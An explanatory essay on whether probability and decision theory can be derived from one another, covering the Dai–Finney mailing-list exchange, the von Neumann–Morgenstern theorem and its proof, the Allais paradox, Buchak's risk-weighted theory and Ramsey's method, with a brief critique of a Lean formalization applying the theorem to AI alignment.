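# Probability theory and decision theory: whether either can be derived from the other, and what von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies for AI agents

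## What are probability theory and decision theory, and what would deriving one from the other mean?

Probability theory is the mathematics of how likely things are, and it provides rules for working out some probabilities from others. Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, or anything else that can deliberate and act) chooses or ought to choose between options, especially when the agent does not know how each option will turn out. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out the first mathematics of probability in seventeenth-century France, in letters about games of chance, and Border (1984), in *Aspects of normative decision theory*, counts their theory as the first example of decision theory too. The modern axioms of probability do not mention choice, but expected utility theory, the standard form of decision theory, still has a probability function among its basic components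 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility*, 2022).

### The exchange between Dai and Finney

On 15 March 1998, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, the cryptographer Wei Dai put a version of this question to a mailing list. Dai, who proposed the digital currency b-money later that year, had founded the list two months earlier. Its announcement, *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (Dai, 1998), invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist, and suggested asking what probabilities one should assign to being in one universe or another. If every universe is real, it is not obvious what those probabilities refer to.

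The programmer Hal Finney replied the next day. *Re: probability and decision theory* (Finney, 1998) quotes Dai's question, "Does probability have any meaning outside the context of decision theory?" Dai thought not. In that case, choosing a theory of probability comes down to choosing a decision theory, and Dai asked on what basis anyone could do that. One could accept the decision theory that correctly predicts how real agents behave, but weighing predictions against evidence takes probabilistic reasoning. If probability belongs to decision theory, testing a decision theory this way already relies on the theory being tested. Dai called this circular and asked whether anyone saw a way out.

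Finney proposed using evolution to compare theories of probability. Human beings are replicators whose instinctive grasp of probability developed over a long time, and one could build a toy universe of evolving replicators to see which theories serve them best. Finney saw no paradox in using probability to study evolution, because probability and logic have worked well on a wide range of problems, even if they work less well on the puzzles about copied people that Dai liked to raise.

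This explains how creatures might come to reason with probabilities, but it does less to show that they are right to do so. Luck affects any single run of the toy universe, so the experimenter would have to judge the replicators by how they do over many runs, which is itself probabilistic reasoning. Dai was asking what justifies the kind of reasoning that Finney was content to use.

Dai's postscript offered a partial solution. A decision theory might have two roles, one normative (how agents should act) and one positive (how they do act), and a different theory might fill each. Someone who had accepted a normative theory could use its probabilities to decide which positive theory to believe. That avoids the circularity for positive theories, though Dai admitted that the basis for choosing the normative one remained unclear. Finney did not see the point of the split, because if people follow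 the theory of how they should act, the same theory will predict what they do. But people often don't follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about many real choices, but this doesn't settle whether people should choose by it. Dekel and Lipman (2021) point out that economists still work on both projects under one name.

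The disagreement continued in *relevance of the real measure* (Finney and Dai, 2001), where Finney objected to treating "measure", the weight a theory gives to each universe, as a free parameter. For Finney, measure governs what a person can expect to experience, whatever that person chooses or cares about.

### Probabilities, credences and chances

Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability its standard axioms in 1933. They start from a set of possibilities, such as the six faces of a die, and treat events as subsets of it: "even" is the subset {2, 4, 6}. A probability function P gives each event a number, subject to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) states along these lines:

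- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
- P(Ω) = 1, where Ω is the whole set of possibilities.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen.

The last condition is finite additivity. Kolmogorov also adopted a stronger version for infinite sequences of events, which remains controversial. Conditional probability, the probability of A given B, is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0.

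For a fair die, the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

The axioms do not fix the starting numbers. A loaded die satisfies them as well as a fair one. Lengths and masses also satisfy them when scaled to total 1, but they are not probabilities, so something beyond the axioms has to settle what P stands for.

Two readings of probability matter most here. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A chance is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, such as the probability of roughly 0.0004 that a given radium atom decays within a year. The two can differ. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody has looked. The chance of heads on the next toss is 1 or 0, but a sensible credence is 0.5. Some philosophers add another notion, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis,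 which need not match anyone's actual belief. Dai's question makes most sense for credences, since it is much harder to believe that a radium atom's chance of decaying depends on there being a decision-maker.

### Preference and utility

Decision theory starts from preference. An agent weakly prefers B to A when they regard B as at least as good as A. If they also regard A as at least as good as B, they are indifferent; if not, they strictly prefer B. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, while many economists identify it with the choices themselves. Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. If preferences are choices, completeness holds almost automatically, because an agent who has to choose will choose something. If they are judgements, the agent may have none about some pairs of options.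 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal. Mohs' scale of mineral hardness is ordinal in this sense. Topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Interval-scale utility also represents how large one gap between outcomes is compared with another.

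To measure gaps, one needs lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Take a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the probabilities until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets

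(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4 but represents the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. In general, multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the represented preferences unchanged. An outcome therefore has no absolute utility, and the numbers alone give no basis for comparing one person's utilities with another's.

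This procedure assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem replaces that assumption with axioms about preference.

### An umbrella and a 60% probability of rain

Most decisions do not come packaged as lotteries. Decision theorists describe them with acts, states and outcomes. An act is what the agent chooses, a state is a way the world may be that the agent does not control, and an outcome is what the act yields in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility works through the case of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

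| Act | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: utility 5 | dry but encumbered: utility 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: utility 0 | dry and free: utility 10 |

The expected utilities are:

- Take: (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 5) = 5
- Leave: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4

The walker should take the umbrella. If being wet is instead worth 2, being encumbered 4, and being dry and free 8, then taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4. The walker should now leave the umbrella, even though the walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order as before.

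The two sets of numbers represent different preferences. In the first set, being encumbered lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker should carry the umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 1/2. In the second, it lies only a third of the way up, so the probability must be above 2/3. At a probability of 0.6, the walker should therefore carry the umbrella under the first set but not under the second. Expected utility theory needs an interval scale because ordinal utility gives only the order of the outcomes, not the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

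### Risk and uncertainty

The walker's 0.6 is an opinion about the weather, whereas in a casino the rules of the game would supply the probability. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), reserved the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Decision theorists have since softened the contrast slightly, and speak of choice under risk when the options come with probabilities attached and choice under uncertainty when the agent must supply them. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have excellent weather statistics for the region and still be choosing under uncertainty, because she must judge how far to trust the data and whether they apply to that day.

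Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers choice under risk. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers choice under uncertainty, and it yields probabilities when none are stated.

Both are representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising some numerical quantity. In the simplest example, an agent has preferences over a finite set of options. If those preferences are complete and transitive (whoever weakly prefers B to A and C to B also weakly prefers C to A), then some ordinal utility function matches them, and the agent always favours the option with the higher number. The agent need not have numbers in mind or have heard of utility.

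### Four senses of "derive"

Probabilities, utilities and preferences are so closely related that theorists have repeatedly taken some of them as given and derived the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on probability gives several examples. The *Port Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, derived preferences from probabilities and utilities. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities from utilities and preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from probabilities and preferences. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. People call all of these derivations, but the word covers at least four different achievements.

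The most ambitious is definition. De Finetti held that a person's probability for an event is the rate at which they would trade a prize that depends on the event for a sure sum. On this view, someone who would either buy or sell for $6 a ticket that pays $10 if it rains has a probability of 0.6 for rain, and there is no further fact about their probability. Dai's 1998 claim was of this kind, since Dai denied that probability means anything apart from choice. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai 2009) went further. In it, Dai considered four readings of the weights that people give to possible worlds and leaned towards the one on which the weights represent how much a person cares about each world. Dai's main reason was that every choice of starting weights looks arbitrary, and arbitrariness is easier to accept in values than in beliefs.

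Measurement asks for less. A thermometer measures temperature without being what temperature is, and choices might reveal credences in the same way. Suppose that the first walker's umbrella is heavier than before, so that carrying it is worth 4 instead of 5, and that the walker is now indifferent between taking and leaving it. Ramsey's formula for such cases divides one difference in utility by another:

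P(rain) = (u(encumbered) − u(free)) / (u(wet) − u(free)) = (4 − 10) / (0 − 10) = 0.6.

An onlooker who knows the walker's utilities can infer the walker's credence from a choice, but this method can fail. Ramsey noticed that offering someone a bet may change the opinion the bet was meant to reveal. A person may also think rain likely and still choose foolishly. These are measurement errors for someone who only wants to measure credences, but a more serious problem for someone who defines credence as whatever the choices indicate.

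Justifying a theory's rules means giving reasons to follow them. One argument that credences should obey Kolmogorov's axioms appeals to decisions. A person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay $1.20 for a pair of bets that is certain to return $1. Justification can also run the other way, from probability to decisions, as when someone defends maximising expected utility on the ground that it probably gives better results in the long run. Dai (2004), *recommended books*, lists James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* with the question of what justifies representing degrees of belief by probabilities.

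In the last sense, deduction, one set of axioms follows logically from the other. Savage's axioms concern preferences between acts and do not mention probability, yet they entail that a unique probability function, at least finitely additive, represents the agent's beliefs. The reverse deduction looks hopeless without extra premises, because Kolmogorov's axioms hold of lengths as well as of credences, and no rule for choosing follows from facts about lengths.

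Deriving one theory from the other in one sense does not mean deriving it in the others. Betting prices can measure the credences of someone whose credences break every rule, so a method of measurement justifies nothing by itself. A deduction is only as persuasive as its premises. Dai's circle is a problem for justification in particular. Savage's proof can be checked without probabilistic reasoning, but asking why an agent should accept Savage's axioms leads back to the question that Dai's postscript left open.

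## What did von Neumann and Morgenstern prove?

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern deduced utilities from preferences between lotteries. The first edition (1944) set out the axioms, and the second (1947) added the proof.

The result answered the many economists, known as ordinalists, who held that preferences only rank outcomes and that economics should stop treating utility as a quantity. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, this view seriously threatened expected utility, because an agent cannot maximise the average of a quantity that does not exist. Ramsey had pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking of outcomes. Von Neumann later had the same idea and published a simpler version of it.

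### The four axioms

A ≼ B means that the agent regards B as at least as good as A, A ≺ B that it strictly prefers B, and A ∼ B that it is indifferent between them. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries, and the agent's preferences must cover every lottery built by mixing others.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
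| Completeness | A ≼ B or B ≼ A | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C | If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. |
| Continuity | If A ≼ B ≼ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some lottery between a worse and a better option is exactly as good as an option ranked between them. |
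| Independence | For any C, and any p above 0 and up to 1: A ≼ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≼ pB + (1 − p)C | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. |

Many philosophers doubt completeness, since rationality may constrain the judgements an agent makes without obliging the agent to judge every pair.

The usual argument for transitivity is a money pump. Suppose an agent regards B as at least as good as A, and C as at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. An agent that starts with A is willing to swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A. It ends up with A again, but has one dollar less. Larry Temkin and some other philosophers doubt the axiom because different considerations may matter most in different comparisons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry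 on decision theory, a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by looks, so the buyer's preferences need not be transitive. John Broome would answer that the value of a fully described car cannot depend on which other car the buyer compares it with. If the comparison changes what the buyer would be getting, the description of the car should include that change.

The words "exactly when" in the independence axiom rule out preferences that disappear when a third lottery is mixed in. For example, a traveller who cares only about certainty might consider a sure trip to Cardiff best and every other lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam equally bad. Mixing in a third lottery never reverses this traveller's preferences, but it can turn a preference into indifference. The traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, yet is indifferent between a 50% chance of each and Amsterdam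 for certain. No utility function represents these preferences, because a 99% chance of Cardiff would have a higher expected utility than a 1% chance, and the traveller is indifferent between the two.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries L and M,

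L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M).

Here EU(L) is the expected utility of L. If L yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that if another function v represents the same preferences in this way, then v = a·u + b for some positive number a and some number b. The preferences therefore determine everything about u except its zero point and its unit.

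The proof that the axioms lead to a utility function has six steps.

1. Find the extremes. The agent can rank all the outcomes, and there are finitely many, so there is a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant function will serve as u. Assume from here on that b is strictly better.
2. Show that a higher chance of b is always better. Take a lottery with a 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of w. By independence it is better than w for certain. A lottery with a 30% chance of b is a half-and-half mixture of the 60% lottery and w. By independence again, replacing half of the 60% lottery with something worse makes it worse, so the agent prefers 60% to 30%. The same reasoning works for any two chances.
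3. Grade each outcome. By continuity, for every outcome x some lottery between b and w is exactly as good as x. Let u(x) be the chance of b in that lottery. By step 2 there is only one such chance.
4. Substitute. Take any lottery L and replace each of its outcomes with the equally good lottery from step 3. By independence, the agent is indifferent between L and the result.
5. Reduce. The new lottery has two stages, but in the end it yields only b or w. Its overall chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is EU(L).
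6. Compare. Every lottery is now exactly as good as some chance of b, and by step 2 the agent prefers the higher chance. So the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The traveller who is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise) has u(Amsterdam) = 0, u(Bangkok) = 3/4 and u(Cardiff) = 1. Consider two lotteries:

| Lottery | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
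|---|---|---|---|
| L | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| M | 10% | 80% | 10% |

L gives a higher chance of the best city, but M gives a lower chance of the worst, so the ranking of the cities doesn't settle which to take. Replacing Bangkok with its equivalent turns L's 50% chance of Bangkok into a 37.5% chance of Cardiff, bringing L's total chance of Cardiff to 67.5%. The same replacement turns M's 80% chance of Bangkok into a 60% chance of Cardiff, bringing M's total to 70%, so the traveller prefers M.

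Uniqueness follows from step 3. Suppose v also represents the agent's preferences. Since x is exactly as good as a u(x) chance of b,

v(x) = u(x)·v(b) + (1 − u(x))·v(w) = (v(b) − v(w))·u(x) + v(w).

This has the theorem's form, a·u + b, where the multiplier is v(b) − v(w) and the constant is v(w). Any other change to u alters the preferences it represents, even if the outcomes stay in the same order, as they did in the walker's two sets of utilities.

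The converse, that anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the four axioms, is easier to prove. The expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C is p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(C). When an agent compares this lottery with pB + (1 − p)C, the terms for C cancel, so independence holds. The other three axioms follow from facts about ordinary numbers.

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, checked the argument by computer using Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The current text, *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026), covers both directions of the theorem and uses continuity and independence in the forms given above. Parsert and Kaliszyk also had to prove a small lemma about swapping equally good lotteries that they say the literature never mentions.

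*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives another proof in a similar program, Lean 4, and includes the uniqueness clause. But its continuity axiom is too strong. The axiom implies that whenever A ≼ B ≼ C and A ≺ C, some mixture of A and C is strictly better than B. If B is C itself, some mixture of A and C must be better than C, which independence forbids. Li's axioms can therefore hold only for an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries. Lean checked that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but it did not check that the axioms fit the agents they are meant to describe. Requiring B to lie strictly between A and C would fix the problem.

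### Probabilities are an input

The theorem derives utilities from preferences, but it takes probabilities as given. The agent compares lotteries with stated probabilities, and the last two axioms, continuity and independence, can't be written without them. Step 5 multiplies and adds those probabilities by the ordinary rules. The utilities in the proof are also probabilities, since Bangkok's utility of 3/4 is a chance of going to Cardiff.

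Step 5 also assumes that the agent cares only about the overall chances. Someone who enjoys suspense might prefer having to win two draws, each with a 50% chance of success, to having to win a single draw with a 25% chance. The theorem does not cover that person unless the outcomes include the suspense.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern knowingly took probability for granted. They treated it as long-run frequency because they needed numbers to build on and thought a subjective notion of probability would not supply them. In a footnote they added that anyone who objected to the frequency reading could axiomatise probability and preference together, but they left that for another occasion. Savage later did this, using their theorem to obtain the utilities.

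For the same reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the theorem as a way of measuring how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another rather than as a full decision theory.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of 100 numbered tickets comes up at random, and the prizes are as follows:

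| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. In the first choice they can have $2,400 for sure, and a slightly larger prize does not seem worth the risk of getting nothing. In the second they may well get nothing whichever they choose, so they accept one more losing ticket for the larger prize.

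We can see the conflict with independence by considering the first 34 tickets. Under L1 and L3, they amount to a lottery G with a 1/34 chance of nothing and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Under L2 and L4, they amount to $2,400 for certain. So L1 is a mixture of G and $2,400 in the proportion 34 to 66, and L2 is the same mixture with $2,400 in place of G. L3 mixes G with $0 in the same proportion, and L4 mixes $2,400 with $0. By independence, a person who prefers G to $2,400 should prefer L1 to L2 and L3 to L4, and a person who prefers $2,400 to G should prefer L2 to L1 and L4 to L3.

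The algebra gives the same result:

EU(L1) − EU(L2) = 0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500) − 0.34u($2,400) = EU(L3) − EU(L4).

The two differences are equal for every utility function, so they cannot have opposite signs, even for an agent who is cautious about money. For example, if utility is the square root of the number of dollars, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An agent with this utility function takes the sure $2,400, but also prefers L4 to L3.

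The common choices are evidence that many people do not maximise the expected utility of money. They count against independence as a standard of rationality only if those people are not making a mistake. Savage at first made the common choices too, but concluded that one of them was an error after setting the problem out in a table of numbered tickets. Others look at the same table and keep both preferences.

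### Buchak's risk-weighted alternative

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people can rationally have Allais's preferences. In expected utility theory, an agent's preferences depend on how likely the outcomes are and how much the agent values them. Buchak adds a third factor, which is how much the agent cares about improving on the worst result when the improvement comes only with some probability. A function r turns each probability into a weight, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. List a lottery's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

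u(x₁) + r(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(Pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

The calculation starts from the guaranteed minimum and adds each possible improvement multiplied by its weight. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. An agent who dislikes risk gives improvements less weight than their probability.

Suppose utility equals dollars and r(p) = p^1.25. Then:

- L1: (0.9875 × 2,400) + (0.2501 × 100) ≈ 2,395
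- L2: 2,400
- L3: 0.2501 × 2,500 ≈ 625
- L4: 0.2596 × 2,400 ≈ 623

This agent prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, as many people do.

Buchak also has a representation theorem, with a weaker axiom in place of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related puzzle about expected utility theory, which seems to prescribe both having consistent preferences and preferring the means to one's ends. Representation theorems make these look like a single requirement, but there are many ways to have consistent preferences. If Buchak's agents count as consistent, consistency alone does not lead to expected utility.

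The main problem with the theory arises when choices come in sequence. Suppose the agent above has a ticket that pays $2,400 if its number is 35 or higher. If the number is lower, the agent may choose between $2,400 and G. Before the agent learns anything about the number, planning to take the $2,400 is the same as choosing L2, and planning to take G is the same as choosing L1, so the agent plans to take the $2,400. But once the agent learns that the number is 34 or lower, G has a risk-weighted value of about 2,408, and the agent prefers G. An agent that foresaw this change would pay almost $5 in advance to have G removed. It would do better to keep the $5 and stick to the plan, and some defenders of such preferences say that a rational agent can do so. An expected utility maximiser does not face the problem, because independence makes its ranking of the plans agree with its later ranking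 of the options.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

Another response is to keep independence and describe the outcomes differently. Ticket 1 pays nothing under both L1 and L3, but someone who took L1 knows they gave up a certain $2,400, while someone who took L3 would probably have got nothing anyway. If the first outcome is worse, the table should not list both as "$0", and the common choices do not violate independence.

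The regret has to be fairly large. If utility equals dollars, L1 has an expected utility of 2,409 without regret. Ticket 1 has a probability of 0.01, so regret brings L1 below 2,400 only if it is as bad as losing more than $900.

Broome makes the same move to defend transitivity, and it risks making the axioms empty. If any difference between two situations can make the outcomes different, then no pattern of choice violates the axioms. Even the victim of the money pump could say that having A after owning C is a different outcome from having A at the start. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This rule keeps the axioms from being empty, but it requires deciding which preferences are rational before applying the axioms, and decision theorists usually hope to leave such questions aside.

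Another difficulty, a technical one, is that the theorem requires preferences over all lotteries on the listed outcomes, including those that yield one outcome for certain. If an outcome is "nothing, through bad luck", it is hard to see what receiving it for certain would mean.

Finally, some people may make Allais's choices without expecting any regret. Buchak thinks they can care about features of the whole lottery, such as how bad its worst result is, that do not belong to any single outcome. Including regret in the descriptions of outcomes works well for people who would feel it, but for the others it seems to mean inventing a feeling to save the axiom.

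### Continuity and the risk of death

Continuity implies that no outcome is infinitely bad. Suppose someone prefers their present situation with an extra $10 to their present situation, and prefers their present situation to death. By continuity, some lottery between death and the extra $10 is exactly as good for them as their present situation. If the chance of death were any smaller, the gamble would be worth taking. Many people think they would refuse such a gamble however small the chance of death.

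The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Crossing carries a very small chance of being killed by a car and a high chance of being $10 richer. People take gambles like this all the time without thinking of them as gambles.

The reply is convincing about most people, but it does not show that rationality requires continuity. An agent who always chooses the higher chance of survival, and considers money only when the chances are equal, satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity. No single utility function can represent these preferences, but two can, with the second used to break ties. Almost every action changes the chance of death a little, so money and everything else besides survival would hardly ever affect this agent's choices. That seems a good reason not to want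 these preferences, but it does not make them inconsistent.

### Being describable as a maximiser and being built as one

The proof starts with preferences and constructs the utility function from them. M has a higher expected utility than L because the traveller prefers M to L, not the other way around. The theorem therefore does not imply that an agent contains a utility function or calculates with one.

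A clerk could choose between lotteries by looking up each pair in an endless table and taking whichever one is ticked. If the ticks conform to the axioms, the clerk's choices maximise expected utility, although there are no utilities in the table or in the clerk's head. Conversely, a program designed to maximise expected utility can violate the axioms. Suppose the program calculates expected utilities from the traveller's stored utilities and rounds the results to one decimal place. It will prefer a 66% chance of Cardiff to a 64% chance, because these round to 0.7 and 0.6, but it will be indifferent between 33% and 32%, which both round to 0.3. The second pair is the first with each lottery mixed half-and-half with Amsterdam, so the program violates independence and the theorem does not describe its choices.

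Even when the theorem applies, the agent maximises other quantities besides expected utility. For example, if utilities run from 0 to 1, squaring the expected utilities doesn't change their order, so the agent also maximises the square of expected utility. The uniqueness clause fixes the utility scale only after someone has chosen to represent the agent by an expected value.

It is also possible to know that a utility function exists without knowing what it is. Li offers Lean code for applying the theorem to AI, but the function that should construct utilities from preferences is a placeholder that assigns 0 to every outcome. An observer who can question the agent can estimate its utilities. The observer could ask whether the traveller prefers Bangkok to a 50% chance of Cardiff, then ask about a 75% chance if the answer is yes or a 25% chance if it is no, and keep halving the range. Ten questions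 locate Bangkok's utility to within a thousandth. The observer then has a utility function for the traveller, even if the traveller has never used one.

Satisfying the axioms also doesn't make an agent's aims good. If we reverse the traveller's utilities, so that Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 1/4 and Cardiff 0, the new preferences still satisfy all four axioms. The preferences of a poisoner who maximises the expected number of victims satisfy them too.

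Li's application to AI shows that good aims have to come from outside the axioms. Li defines an AI system's preferences as "aligned", meaning that they fit human values, if they satisfy the axioms and two further requirements, one about deferring to human preferences and one about safety. In Li's code, the safety requirement is that for every lottery with some chance of a catastrophe, there is a lottery at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so even an agent that preferred catastrophes to everything else would meet this requirement.

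## Can probabilities be derived from preferences?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern could measure utilities only because the probabilities in their lotteries were given. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Ramsey had already sketched a method that assumes neither utilities nor probabilities. It uses a single event to measure an agent's utilities, then uses those utilities to measure the agent's credences. Savage's 1954 theorem derives the credences first, then the utilities.

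### Ramsey's method

The old way to measure a belief is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept. Ramsey thought this basically sound but saw two problems with it, as Gaifman and Liu explain in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many, and some people like or dislike betting for its own sake. Ramsey therefore wanted to state the stakes in units of utility. But choices between gambles depend on credences as well as utilities, so he first needed gambles in which the credences cancel out.

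The method, which Elliott (2017) reconstructs in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, goes roughly as follows.

1. Find out how the agent ranks outcomes, and gambles of the form "A if p, B if not".
2. Find a proposition h that is ethically neutral, meaning that the agent does not care in itself whether h is true, and that the agent believes to degree 1/2. The test is to take two outcomes, one better than the other, and swap them. If the agent is indifferent between "A if h, B if not" and "B if h, A if not", the agent's credence in h is 1/2. A higher credence would favour the gamble that gives the better outcome if h is true.
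3. Use h to compare gaps in utility. If "A if h, D if not" is exactly as good as "B if h, C if not", then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), because every outcome has the same weight of 1/2. So the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D.
4. Build a utility scale from these equal gaps, as one marks off a ruler.
5. Read off the agent's credence in any other proposition p with the formula that gave the walker's credence in rain. If C for sure is as good as "A if p, B if not", then P(p) = (u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B)).

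Take the traveller again, and add Dublin to the three cities. Someone is about to toss a coin, and the traveller doesn't care how it lands. Keep u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, and suppose the traveller is indifferent between the two options in each row:

| Option | Equally good option | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff if heads, Amsterdam if tails | Amsterdam if heads, Cardiff if tails | P(heads) = 1/2 |
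| Cardiff if heads, Amsterdam if tails | Dublin for sure | u(Dublin) = 1/2 |
| Cardiff if heads, Dublin if tails | Bangkok for sure | u(Bangkok) = 3/4 |
| Bangkok if the home team wins on Saturday, Amsterdam if not | Dublin for sure | P(win) = (1/2 − 0) / (3/4 − 0) = 2/3 |

Nobody has told the traveller any probabilities. Even the coin's 1/2 comes from the traveller's indifference to swapping the prizes.

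The credence that the method gives must not depend on the prizes. With a credence of 2/3 in a win, "Cardiff if the home team wins, Dublin if not" has an expected utility of 5/6, so the traveller should prefer it to Bangkok. If the traveller were indifferent between them, the formula would give (3/4 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1/2 instead of 2/3, and there would be no single credence. Ramsey excluded such cases with an extra axiom. Gaifman and Liu object that this axiom is a disguised assumption that the agent has degrees of belief and values gambles at their expected utility, which is much of what the method was supposed to establish.

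The formula also guarantees that credences in p and not-p sum to 1. Swapping A and B in it gives (u(C) − u(A)) / (u(B) − u(A)), which always equals 1 − P(p). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* lists this rule among the definition's presuppositions. The method therefore could not detect that someone had a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain.

Ramsey openly assumed a theory of behaviour in which people do what they think is most likely to get them what they want. He knew the theory was not strictly true, but compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which physicists still use although it is false. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

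Ramsey's use of ethically neutral propositions has also drawn objections. He needed them because the truth of a proposition can change what an outcome is worth. In an example of Elliott's, someone owns a puppy in one outcome and a kitten in another, and the gamble depends on whether puppies spread disease. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel doubted that any proposition is neutral for anyone. You may not care whether Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs on his head, but you would in a world where you had bet on it. Elliott answers that Ramsey meant to compare worlds that differ only in the number of hairs, with the payouts of all bets held fixed. The more serious difficulty is that Ramsey explained "differ only in" using logical atomism, a theory few philosophers now accept, on which each basic proposition could be true or false regardless of the others. Elliott proves several theorems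 in Ramsey's style that don't require neutral propositions.

### Savage's omelette

Ramsey never gave a full proof, and Savage made the approach famous. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972) introduces the theory with the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
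|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
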